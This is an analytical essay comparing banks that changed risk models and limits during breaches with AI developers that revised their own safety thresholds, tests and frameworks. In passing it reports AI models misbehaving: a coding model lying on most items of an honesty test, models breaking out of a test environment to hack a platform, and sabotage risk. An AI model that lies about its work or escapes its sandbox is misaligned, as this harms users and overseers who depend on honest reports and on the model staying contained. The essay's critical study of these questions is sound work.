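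*In the Matter of Deutsche Bank AG* (2015), an order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case, traces the bank's methods. The table gives the bank's figures for the accounts and for negotiations over the same contracts.

| Date | Method | Gap risk ($ millions) | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2007 | 15% deduction from the contracts' value | 200 | Accounts |
| First quarter of 2008 | Deduction frozen at the end-2007 amount | 200 | Accounts |
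| Second quarter | Trading desk's model | 20 | Accounts |
| Third quarter | Model's mid-September figure, frozen | 78 | Accounts |
| From 1 October | No deduction | 0 | Accounts |
| 14 December | Trading desk's model | about 1,500 | Negotiations |
| 15 December | Black–Scholes, a standard formula for pricing options | 3,300 | Negotiations |

During 2008 the value of the contracts quadrupled, from $2.63 billion to $10.65 billion. A deduction that had grown in proportion would have risen from $200 million to about $800 million. The figure in the accounts rose once, from $20 million to $78 million, because the desk's model responded to the turmoil around Lehman's collapse. The bank then froze the figure and stopped using the model two weeks later. By mid-December the same model gave a figure 19 times as high.

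The bank said it made no deduction because it had no reliable way to measure gap risk. This was partly true, since the contracts had no active market and the industry had no standard model. But when a risk is large and hard to measure, a rough estimate is usually better than zero. The bank also had another model, which its Market Risk Management group had tested on a few of the contracts in March and calibrated to market data. The bank chose instead to develop the trading desk's model, which it did not calibrate. An expert working for the SEC later rebuilt the rejected model and estimated that the gap risk was at least $1.5 billion at the end of 2008.

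The December figures are the strongest evidence. The bank was negotiating with Canadian governments over the contracts, and a high estimate helped it argue that a proposed 18-month ban on asking for more collateral would be costly. This gave the bank an incentive to exaggerate, so the $3.3 billion may be too high. But if employees could estimate the risk for a negotiation, they could also have estimated it for the accounts, even if the result was uncertain.

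Staff did not write down why they stopped measuring gap risk, although the bank's policies required them to do so at the time. When they later tried to reconstruct the decision, they could not establish who had been responsible. The department that should have checked the method took no part, and its head expressed concern when he found out. The bank did buy options that would pay out if the US stock market fell, so it was still aware of the risk.

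In May 2015, Deutsche Bank agreed to pay $55 million without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The bank's press statement, *Settlement with U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2015), notes that the SEC brought no charges against individuals. The SEC accused the bank of misstating its accounts, not of losing money because the collateral fell short. The case is therefore good evidence of how the bank chose its methods, but not that the choice led to a loss.

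### Raised limits and a missing deal at Lehman Brothers

Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that went bankrupt in September 2008, mainly raised its limits. The most important limit was on its "risk appetite". Lehman's *SEC Risk Appetite, Risk Equity Review for CSE* (2005), a presentation for its regulator, defines this as the revenue the firm was "prepared to lose" in a year, at 95% confidence.

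At the end of 2006 Lehman raised the limit for 2007 from $2.3 billion to $3.3 billion. Its chief risk officer, Madelyn Antoncic, had argued for $2.6 or $2.7 billion, but other senior managers wanted more. The directors learned of the increase in January and agreed that the firm needed to take more risk to compete.

Management can raise a limit openly and still justify it with a convenient change of method. Lehman calculated its limit with a formula that allowed more risk when it expected more revenue, and it changed the formula to justify a limit of $3.3 billion. The previous year's formula would have given a limit several hundred million dollars lower. Anyone checking a limit therefore needs to know how the firm calculated both the limit and the risk figure compared with it.

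In May 2007 Lehman committed to help buy Archstone, a large owner of apartment buildings. It normally included a deal in its risk figures as soon as it made the commitment, but it left Archstone out for almost three months. Counting the deal from the start would have put Lehman over its firm-wide limit for much of that time. The risk managers said that their early calculations for the riskiest part of the deal gave varying results that they considered unreasonable. They may well have been sincere, but leaving the deal out had the same effect as Deutsche Bank's decision to stop measuring gap risk, because Lehman counted the risk as zero when it could not measure it precisely. Antoncic later said that she had not known about the omission and "hit the roof" when a colleague told her.

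Lehman added Archstone to its figures in August and raised the limit again, to $3.5 billion, on 7 September. On 11 September managers told a board committee that the firm was within its limit. This was correct for the average reading in August, but the reading on 11 September was $97 million over the new limit.

When Lehman's full board met on 15 October, the chief financial officer, Christopher O'Meara, disclosed a breach. He reported an average of $3.7 billion for the previous month, but not that day's reading of $4.27 billion, which was 22% over the limit. He also had the limit removed from a chart that the directors usually received. He explained that he preferred to discuss the excess in person and did not want the directors to conclude that the firm was out of bounds. Lehman later raised the limit to $4.0 billion.

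Lehman had the opposite problem with its stress tests, which it kept unchanged for too long. When it introduced them in about 2005, it left out commercial property and private equity, which made little difference because it owned little of either. It then bought a great deal of both without updating the tests. In 2008 its staff tried including these assets, and one test gave a possible loss of $9.4 billion, of which $7.4 billion came from assets that the regular tests excluded. A rule against changing risk measures would have prevented Lehman from correcting the tests.

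The SEC knew about the breaches but did not second-guess Lehman's business decisions as long as staff reported them to senior managers. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which also supervised the firm, examined its property business in 2008 and criticised it for buying Archstone in excess of its limits. By then Lehman already owned its share. The firm's heavy borrowing and its unsold property and loans contributed more to its failure than the way it calculated a limit. But omitting the deal and raising the limits delayed a discussion that several directors later said they would have wanted.

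### Readings that people disbelieved or waived

Credit Suisse had a second limit for Archegos, which capped its potential exposure. This measure estimated, at 95% confidence, the most the bank could lose if Archegos defaulted. In January 2020 the bank replaced the model behind the measure. For swaps on shares, it adopted an interim version that staff expected to give cautious estimates. Estimates rose for many clients. Staff found that bad data and calculation errors explained some of the large increases, and they began to discount high estimates in general.

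In August 2020 Archegos's potential exposure was more than 25 times its limit of $20 million. The staff were right that the measure had faults, but the stress scenario, which they trusted, also showed Archegos far over its limit. When two measures both show a client over its limit, a firm should be slower to blame the model. A longer parallel run might also have exposed the data problems before everyone learned to ignore the results. Even a new model that gives higher readings can weaken a limit if the people who should act on those readings don't believe them.

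Four currency options traders at National Australia Bank lost A$360 million. The Irish Times' *NAB traders exploited loopholes*, which covers an investigation the bank commissioned from PricewaterhouseCoopers, says that the traders escaped detection for up to three months until junior staff alerted management. The World Socialist Web Site (2004), a partisan outlet that drew on the same investigation, reported that the traders' team had exceeded its daily VaR limits hundreds of times in 2003. The joint head of foreign exchange trading authorised each breach, and nobody investigated them.

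The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), the country's bank supervisor, criticised National Australia Bank (NAB) for having no formal policy on limit breaches, according to *NAB releases Apra report*, an article on Risk.net. APRA also considered the bank's VaR figures for currency options inaccurate. An inaccurate model should be repaired, but its inaccuracy doesn't justify letting a head of trading waive the limit day after day. The case is a weak parallel to JPMorgan's because there is no good evidence that NAB changed its model to lower the VaR figures, although it disregarded them.

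In January 2003, a year before the losses became public, APRA told the bank's board about concerns over risk management, according to Financial Standard's *APRA raised risk management concerns in January 2003* (2004). Once they did, APRA stopped the desk from trading options until the bank had corrected its failings. It also withdrew permission for the bank to calculate market-risk capital with its internal model, so the bank had to use a standard method set by APRA. In December 2006, APRA closed the last of its required remedies, according to Tyson-Chan's *NAB puts foreign currency trading option issue to bed* (2006).

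### The cases that leave no record

All four firms employed people who could have objected. At Credit Suisse, an independent department agreed to the milder test. Deutsche Bank made its decision without involving the department that should have reviewed it, Lehman's senior managers overrode the chief risk officer, and at National Australia Bank a head of trading gave the approval. These cases cannot show how often internal reviewers stop a bad change, because a successful objection may prevent both the loss and the inquiry that would have recorded it.

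The same selection problem, which also applied to JPMorgan, makes inquiry reports a poor guide to how many model changes are unjustified. Suppose that banks make 100 model changes during limit breaches, of which 20 are unjustified and 80 are justified. Suppose also that an inquiry follows 40% of the unjustified changes, because they tend to end in losses, and 2.5% of the justified ones, because even a bank with a good model can be unlucky. The inquiries would then cover

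20 × 40% = 8 unjustified changes

80 × 2.5% = 2 justified changes

In the ten reports, 80% of the changes would be unjustified, compared with 20% of all changes. The reports would still leave out most of the unjustified changes, the 12 that ended without serious harm.

In October 2020, internal auditors at Credit Suisse counted 180 open breaches of credit limits that new trading or changes in collateral had caused, with an average age of 47 days. Market movements had caused another 824, with an average age of 100 days. Almost nothing is publicly known about these cases apart from Archegos, which is well documented. The auditors counted breaches, not model changes, so their figures don't show how often the bank moved a client to a milder test. Measuring that would require a list of all such changes, including those for clients who never defaulted.

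The best-supported example of a justified change under pressure in these cases is APRA's decision to take away National Australia Bank's internal model. APRA acted during a scandal, but it gave a specific reason, that VaR was inaccurate for the options book, and the bank did not get to choose the replacement. The relief supervisors gave banks in 2020, when the pandemic caused a burst of backtesting exceptions, may be another example. It is harder to find a change that a bank chose for itself during a breach, that lowered the reading, and that later evidence clearly supported. Such changes may be rare, or banks may have had no reason to publish the evidence.

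## AI developers that revised their own tests and thresholds

The bank cases became public because they ended in losses or scandal. Changes by AI developers are easier to find because the companies publish their safety frameworks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also keeps the old versions on its website, some with a marked-up copy that shows what changed. It published nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Outsiders therefore know far more about Anthropic's revisions than about its rivals', but this doesn't mean that Anthropic made more revisions or worse ones.

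The table groups the main changes by how close a model was to the relevant threshold at the time.

| Position of the reading | Developer and date | What changed | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| No known link | Anthropic, October 2024 | Replaced fixed tests with a written case for each model | Fixed tests go out of date |
| No known link | OpenAI, April 2025 | Allowed itself to relax safeguards if a rival lacked them | A rival's release can change the overall risk |
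| Threshold near | Anthropic, March and May 2025 | Dropped a promise to define the next level; narrowed its security standard | Levels are too rigid; the excluded insiders add little risk |
| Threshold near | Anthropic, February 2026 | Removed the lower AI-research threshold and the implied pause | Rivals would not pause; costly thresholds distort judgement |
| Threshold near | Anthropic, April and July 2026 | Reworded the remaining AI-research threshold | The wording was unclear |
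| Threshold reached | xAI, August 2025 | Exempted a coding model from an honesty limit | The limit did not apply to coding models |
| Threshold reached | OpenAI, February 2026 | Took a narrow view of which safeguards a "High" rating required | The wording was ambiguous |

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to hold itself to account. The policy also leaves "judgment calls on policy interpretation" to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who may therefore be able to reinterpret it without the board's approval.

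### Changes with no known link to a reading

Anthropic's 2023 policy tied stronger safeguards to predefined tests. For example, a model triggered them by passing at least half of a list of tasks related to copying itself and operating without human help. The company removed this automatic link in October 2024. It then had to argue in writing that each model was far enough from every threshold, using whatever tests it considered best. It also turned the self-replication threshold into a "checkpoint", which prompts more testing but no longer triggers stronger safeguards.

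Anthropic had a sensible reason for changing the rule. Its best tests changed so often that it was impractical for the board to approve them in advance, and a fixed test can miss a new danger or trigger a warning too early. The new rule also puts the burden of proof on the company. But outsiders could check a number under the old rule, whereas Anthropic now chooses the evidence and judges whether it is strong enough. An employee who wanted a favourable result could therefore get one without changing a rule.

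Anthropic had already departed from the old rule. It reported that it had finished its latest tests three days late and had replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy with others it considered better. It had also run some tests without standard techniques for improving a model's performance, which can make the model look less capable than it is. Anthropic judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal. It then doubled the interval between tests from three months to six, saying the shorter one had led to rushed work. The explanation is plausible, and the company volunteered the failures, but the change also extended a deadline it had just missed.

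OpenAI revised its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. Under a new clause, it may loosen its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

Anthropic had a similar clause in a footnote. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research centre GovAI, points out that the 2023 version applied only in an "extreme emergency". The second version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

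These clauses make one developer's limit depend on what its competitors do. A reckless rival may well make one company's caution less useful, since the public faces the danger anyway. Lehman's directors used a weaker form of this argument when they accepted a higher risk limit so that the firm could compete. OpenAI's clause at least requires an announcement, so it is more like openly raising a limit than changing how risk is measured.

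### Two changes before Claude Opus 4

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In 2023 it promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". Such a promise commits a developer to setting its next limit before it has a model that might exceed that limit.

Anthropic's 2023 policy promised capability thresholds for ASL-4 and tests that would warn of a model approaching them. The company dropped this promise on 31 March 2025. On 22 May it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published the same day, reported that the company had not met the 2023 promise. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated". Anthropic later added that its current policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. This was correct, but the promise had also covered the warning tests.

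Anthropic explained that thresholds do not fall naturally into levels, and promised instead to reconsider all of them whenever it upgraded its safeguards. This is more flexible, but it means the company now reviews its thresholds when a model has reached one of them, or may have, and when it knows how burdensome the others would be.

The word "quietly" in Obsolete's headline is only partly fair. Anthropic recorded the removal and the reason for it in the policy's change log, but the summary on its main web page did not mention the removal.

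Anthropic made the second change on 14 May, eight days before the release, and called it a minor revision. The ASL-3 security standard protects a model's weights, the numbers that a thief would need to run a copy. Anthropic had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the people it had to guard against. It now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state.

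Anthropic's change left both the reading and the threshold alone, but reduced what the company had to do once a model reached the threshold. A trading desk in the same position would still be in breach of its limit but would have to sell less. Anthropic argued that the danger from biological weapons comes mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they are more likely to get one by bypassing its filters than through a theft by one of a few employees. The argument is coherent, but it would have been just as good a year earlier, and Anthropic made the change a week before it first released a model under the standard. Nobody outside the company knows whether it could have met the earlier, wider version of the standard.

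Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 had reached the ASL-3 threshold, but it applied the ASL-3 safeguards because it couldn't rule this out. A company trying only to avoid the burden of those safeguards would not have applied them while the question was unsettled.

### The AI-research threshold

Anthropic changed its threshold for automating AI research more often than any of its other thresholds. A model that speeds up AI research could lead to new dangers faster than anyone can test for them, so the company treats this ability as an early warning.

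| Date | The threshold, in brief |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Lower threshold: it can do all the work of an entry-level researcher. Upper threshold: it dramatically speeds up AI progress |
| February 2026 | AI compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | The doubling refers to AI progress, not to researchers' productivity |
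| July 2026 | Progress is at least double both the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much and the rate expected without its help |

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of the two thresholds from March 2025, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Partly for this reason, it published a report on the danger that the model might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic would have had to make a similar case if the model had crossed the threshold.

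One of the more subjective assessments was a survey of Anthropic's own staff about the model. The company used it in its first Risk Report, a regular publication on the dangers of its models. METR (2026) reviewed the report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the questions were poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. In addition, a "yes" would have disadvantaged the respondents' employer.

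METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The error was small but, like the wrong formula at JPMorgan, it favoured the result that suited the organisation. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low, but it accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

### Version 3.0 and the dropped pause

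On 24 February 2026, two weeks after the announcement about Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) published a complete rewrite of its policy. Williams and Freund show that it replaced the two AI-research thresholds with one, which matched the previous definition of the upper threshold. The new policy dropped the lower threshold, which had become hard to rule out. It also dropped the promise that, if a model reached that threshold, the company would make a full written case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

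Anthropic also stopped implying that it would pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerously capable models without adequate safeguards. In the new version, Anthropic kept its existing protections but turned several future ones into recommendations for the whole industry, including security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model.

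Anthropic has kept part of the pause as a conditional promise. It says it will delay a highly capable model if the company clearly leads its rivals and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all its rivals with such models have stronger protections. But the company decides whether these conditions apply, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell.

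There is no good evidence that Opus 4.6 had crossed the lower threshold, although the timing of the rewrite looks suspicious. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had also been pressing for it for about a year. As with JPMorgan's new VaR model, work began before the reading became a problem, but the change still solved that problem.

Anthropic's main reason was that it could not make the world safe by stopping alone. It argued that if it paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reports that an executive said unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". This is a serious argument about whether to pause, but it has no bearing on whether a model has reached a threshold. A company could accept the argument and still keep the lower threshold as a warning.

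### Do costly thresholds make developers less honest?

Karnofsky's second reason is that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He added that he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result. Gallagher quotes him in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, an advocacy group that tracks AI companies' promises.

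If crossing a threshold could force a company to stop work, everyone at the company has a reason to hope that the model falls below it. That hope makes little difference when the tests are clear, but when the evidence is a staff survey and some expert opinion, people can honestly settle on the answer that lets work continue. The published result then understates the danger, and governments and the public lose the warning that the threshold was supposed to give. Milder consequences should therefore make the results more accurate.

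Karnofsky's account is good evidence that the pressure existed, because he worked at the company and the admission does not flatter it. But he also wanted the policy changed, and the argument helped his case.

Traders want low value-at-risk (VaR) readings because VaR limits constrain them. Banks try to have someone other than the traders run the model, rather than removing the consequences of a breach. If crossing a threshold had no consequences, people might report readings honestly, but the threshold would protect nobody until someone acted on those readings.

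Anthropic could have dropped the pause but kept the lower threshold, with milder consequences such as a duty to publish a detailed report. If thresholds with severe consequences discourage honesty, a developer should want several with mild ones that it can reach without a crisis. Less than five months after removing the lower threshold, Anthropic suggested in Version 3.4 that it "may be sensible to add earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" with lighter requirements.

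Williams and Freund at first disliked the rewrite but came to favour it on balance. They compare three options for Anthropic: pausing and falling behind, keeping the promise and then using the footnote to escape it, or dropping the promise openly and publishing more about its risks. The second would have given the company a reason to argue that its models added little risk. They prefer the third, which Anthropic chose. They had already thought the company was unlikely to pause.

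Their main worry is that other developers will weaken their own promises without becoming more transparent. They also object that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its reports. This second objection is probably the most important, because more disclosure helps only if the company cannot choose what to disclose.

### How the remaining threshold moved, and how Anthropic met it

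Two later revisions affected when the single remaining threshold would apply. Anthropic defines doubling as one year's progress equalling two normal years'. In its illustration, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and a threefold gain in the efficiency of the methods, so the total grows ninefold. Two such years give

9 × 9 = 81

so progress at double speed means growing 81-fold in one year.

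The April 2026 revision made clear that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough to reach the threshold. If AI doubles the pace of efficiency gains, from threefold to ninefold a year, while computing power still triples, the total grows 3 × 9 = 27-fold, which is a year and a half of normal progress. Someone who thought the threshold referred to research productivity might say that the company had reached it, but under the clarified wording the company would be only halfway there.

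In the July revision, Anthropic decided that the threshold would not count cases where AI mostly offsets a slowdown in progress. Suppose that progress on some index once ran at 10 points a year without AI help and now runs at 12, but researchers believe it would have slowed to 5 without AI. Progress is then 2.4 times as fast as it would have been without AI, but only 1.2 times as fast as in the past. This case would not count because the threshold is supposed to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, not steady progress.

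Anthropic has a point, and outsiders can check a past rate more easily than an estimate of what might have happened. But where there was doubt, both revisions chose the stricter definition of doubling, under which fewer situations count as crossing the threshold. Anthropic logged and explained both revisions. It described the April changes as mostly clarifications, and admitted in July that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

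Anthropic's July revision took effect on the 8th, a week before the cut-off date for its second Risk Report. *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes the changed thresholds near the beginning, so readers learn about the new measure together with the new result. JPMorgan gave its investors the new result without telling them that the measure had changed.

By then the automated tests were of little help. A security blogger's review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research had saturated, meaning models scored too well for the results to tell them apart. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a new internal model scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for the released Mythos 5.

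The Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version of the Risk Report.

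In Anthropic's illustration, progress at 1.97 times the normal speed would mean about 76-fold growth in a year, against a threshold of 81-fold. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to distinguish the two. The result then depends on the exact wording and on a second condition, that automation plausibly explains much of the speed-up. Anthropic was fairly confident that other factors had caused the 2025 acceleration, although it thought AI had helped sustain it.

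Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought that it had by November. She works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity and had not seen the confidential evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic withheld from publication most of what the evaluators had found informative.

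On 10 November Anthropic told investors, in a filing for its planned share sale, that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, as the policy allows. The previous day it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold on its own, though it called this assessment uncertain.

After Anthropic made the consequences of crossing a threshold milder, it declared the threshold crossed without waiting to observe the crossing in its current models. This looks like a success for Karnofsky's argument. Anthropic's main obligations are now to keep and analyse logs of its AI development, pursue ambitious security research, test its models' behaviour and publish the results. On 2 December it still listed the July version of the policy as the latest, so it had not reworded the threshold in the three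 weeks after crossing it.

But the company may have made the declaration for reasons other than its milder consequences. METR had published its doubts five days earlier, and a company that misleads investors in a securities filing can face legal action. Progress may also have become too fast to deny. Even if the declaration was honest, it offers less protection because it commits the company to less than it would have a year earlier.

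### Thresholds that developers reached and then reinterpreted

The clearest numerical case is Elon Musk's company xAI. In August 2025 it published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time on the test. The company said the rule did not apply because the model was for coding.

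Coding models often act on their own for long periods, and a false report about what they have done can go unnoticed. A limit on lying is therefore relevant to them, even if it might matter less for a program that mostly writes code. If xAI thought the rule should exempt coding models, it could have written the exemption a week earlier, before it had a score to explain. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which narrowly passed with a score of 49%. The narrow margin is suspicious, but it doesn't show whether xAI had made the model more honest or only better at the test.

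In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework this rating required safeguards against misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. It argued that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act independently over long periods.

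Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, another critic, did not find the wording ambiguous. Even on OpenAI's interpretation, the safeguard would never apply, because it depended on measuring long-range independence, which the company said it had no robust way to do. Anthropic faced similar uncertainty about Claude Opus 4 and took the cautious course, while OpenAI treated long-range independence as absent because it could not measure it, much as Deutsche Bank had done with gap risk.

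Gallagher writes as an advocate, but the sequence of events is easy to check against the companies' documents. Nobody can verify whether the release caused harm that the missing safeguards would have prevented.

Google avoided new risk evaluations by relying on old ones when it updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini model for hard problems, on 12 February 2026. It had promised to evaluate a model again after any material increase in performance. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When the Midas Project asked for new evaluations, a Google spokesperson replied that the update ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model applied. Google later said that it had run additional tests and that they confirmed the launch was safe.

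A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on this new model, which is plausible but unproven. If she is right, users had access to the new model for seven days while the published test results were for its predecessor.

Google DeepMind sets early-warning thresholds below the levels it considers dangerous. Its Gemini 2.5 Pro model reached the one for cyberattacks in 2025, and the laboratory later wrote harder hacking challenges. A harder test gives a lower score, so outsiders need the results of both tests for the same model, the equivalent of a bank's parallel run.

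### Bad results that stood

Developers have also acted on bad results. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, a model it was still developing (Li, 2026, *OpenAI Pauses Some Work on New AI Model Over Cybersecurity Concerns*, Wall Street Journal). "Critical" is the higher of the two danger levels in OpenAI's framework. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, but kept testing the model.

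This is less than a pause in training. OpenAI went further on 18 August, saying it would slow its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to *X-Risk Weekly* (X-Risk Daily, 2026). *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold* (Gonzales, 2026) links the slowdown to the same danger level.

In February OpenAI resolved an uncertainty about GPT-5.3-Codex in its own favour, and in August it resolved one about Astra against itself. The framework may have worked better at the higher level, where the stakes are greater. But in July OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which might have led even a developer with no framework to slow down.

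The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI also delayed Astra's wider release to make its development and testing safer. The company accepted the delay over a danger it had not confirmed, which counts against the idea that a developer will always find a way around its own tests.

Anthropic has also revised a published risk assessment upwards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company discovered a gap in its safeguards that had been open when it published its February Risk Report. Anthropic changed its assessment of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low". It thought the gap was very unlikely to have caused harm, but the discovery made it think other unknown gaps were more likely. The revision changed no threshold and did the company little harm beyond embarrassment,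 but outsiders would probably never have learned of the error without it.

The Astra case shows that internal tests can delay a release, but not how often they do. A developer that drops a model before announcing it may leave no public record, just as bank reviewers may leave none when they stop a bad change. Developers that want credit for caution also have a reason to publicise it.

Mowshowitz expects developers to act sensibly in extreme cases. If a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, he thinks they will change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. If a model seems dangerous but technically falls short, he thinks they will treat it as having crossed. He considers Anthropic's and OpenAI's recent decisions about what to release mostly good. But he wants developers to need much stronger justification for changing a rule while a decision is pending, because people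 in a hurry to release a product are good at finding reasons. This fairly describes the record so far, in which the thresholds often matter less than the judgement of the people applying them.

### What expert grading adds

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades developers on their safety practices. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* covers the July 2026 edition. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories. They relied mostly on public policies, research and company disclosures, and on a survey that five companies completed. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C.

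The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed earlier promises to pause at specified danger thresholds. They called this "moving the goalposts". Anyone can check whether a promise was removed by comparing the old and new documents, so this part of the finding does not depend much on who the reviewers were.

The judgement that the changes undermined safety depends much more on the institute and its reviewers. The institute campaigns for strong action against the dangers of AI, and several of the reviewers are prominent critics of the industry. Williams and Freund read the same Anthropic rewrite and mildly favoured it. They and the reviewers disagree mostly about whether the company would ever have kept its promise to pause, which a grade cannot settle.

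Grading from public documents also unfairly favours developers that never promised to pause, because they have no such promise to break, and developers that keep no archive of old versions, because their changes are harder to detect. The index partly corrects for this by giving marks for disclosure, and Anthropic still came first. But the reviewers mostly saw what the companies chose to publish, so they could establish that a test or threshold had changed but could not run the old and new versions on the same model.

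## Statistical studies of banks that measure their own risk

Inquiries mostly cover banks that got into trouble, so economists have looked for bias across many banks, in good years and bad. They rarely know why a bank chose a particular model, but they can compare its estimates with its later losses or with another bank's estimates of the same risk. They can then check whether the bank's estimates are lower when a high estimate would be expensive.

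### VaR in calm years and in the crisis

A 99% VaR should produce an exception on one trading day in a hundred, or about 0.63 exceptions in a quarter of 63 trading days. *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) examines the VaR figures and exceptions that 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe reported between 2002 and 2013. The banks averaged 0.54 exceptions a quarter, close to the expected 0.63, but that average combines VaR figures that were too high with others that were too low.

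| Period | Exceptions per bank per quarter | Reported VaR compared with an accurate one |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–06 | 0.09 | 28% too high |
| 2007–09 | 1.52 | 15% too low |
| 2010–13 | 0.15 | 21% too high |

The last column is a rough conversion that assumes daily results follow a normal distribution centred on zero, so an accurate 99% VaR is 2.33 standard deviations. In 2002–06 the banks had exceptions on 0.14% of days (0.09 / 63), which corresponds to a VaR of 2.98 standard deviations, or 1.28 times the accurate figure (2.98 / 2.33).

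For most of these years, banks overstated their trading risk. Berkowitz and O'Brien had found the same at six large US banks between 1998 and 2000, as Begley and colleagues note. In *Banks' Next Top Model*, Sizova (2022) used an updated sample of 17 banks and counted only about 0.2 exceptions a quarter from 2011 to 2019. Five of the banks, three of them Canadian, never had enough exceptions to face a higher capital requirement.

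This is evidence against the claim that banks always push their risk readings down. It also makes JPMorgan's year without exceptions under its old model seem less unusual, because large banks in general had fewer exceptions at the time than their models predicted. The comparison is inexact, since the banks' published figures mostly used a 99% VaR and JPMorgan's limit used a 95% VaR.

Banks can overstate VaR without meaning to. Daily results may include fees and gains from trading during the day, which offset losses. A model that relies on data from a turbulent period will also produce high VaR estimates after markets calm down.

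But banks also had a reason to prefer high VaR estimates, because supervisors penalised them for too many exceptions but not for too few. Under the Basel rules of the time, a bank's capital requirement was a multiple of its VaR. The multiple was three for a bank with up to four exceptions in the past year and rose in steps to four for a bank with ten or more. A bank with five exceptions also had to convince its supervisor that its model was sound. A bank with plenty of capital could reduce the risk of these penalties at little expense by setting its VaR somewhat too high.

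### When capital is short

A bank with little capital has more to gain from reporting a low VaR. A low VaR immediately reduces the capital the bank must hold, while the penalty for exceptions comes later or, if markets stay calm, not at all. Begley and colleagues tested whether such banks had more exceptions. Taking more risk should not by itself increase the number of exceptions, since a bank that doubles its positions should also double its VaR.

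The study compared each bank with its own average and with other banks in the same quarter, so neither a permanently poor model nor a shock to all banks could explain the result. When a bank's equity was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more exceptions that quarter. The study estimates that this means a VaR about 20% too low. The rough conversion gives a similar answer. A total of 0.63 + 1.17 = 1.80 exceptions a quarter is 2.9% of days, which implies a VaR of 1.90 standard deviations, 18% below 2.33. The average bank in the sample needed about $1.7 billion of capital for trading risk in 2008, so a 20% cut would have lowered the requirement by over $330 million.

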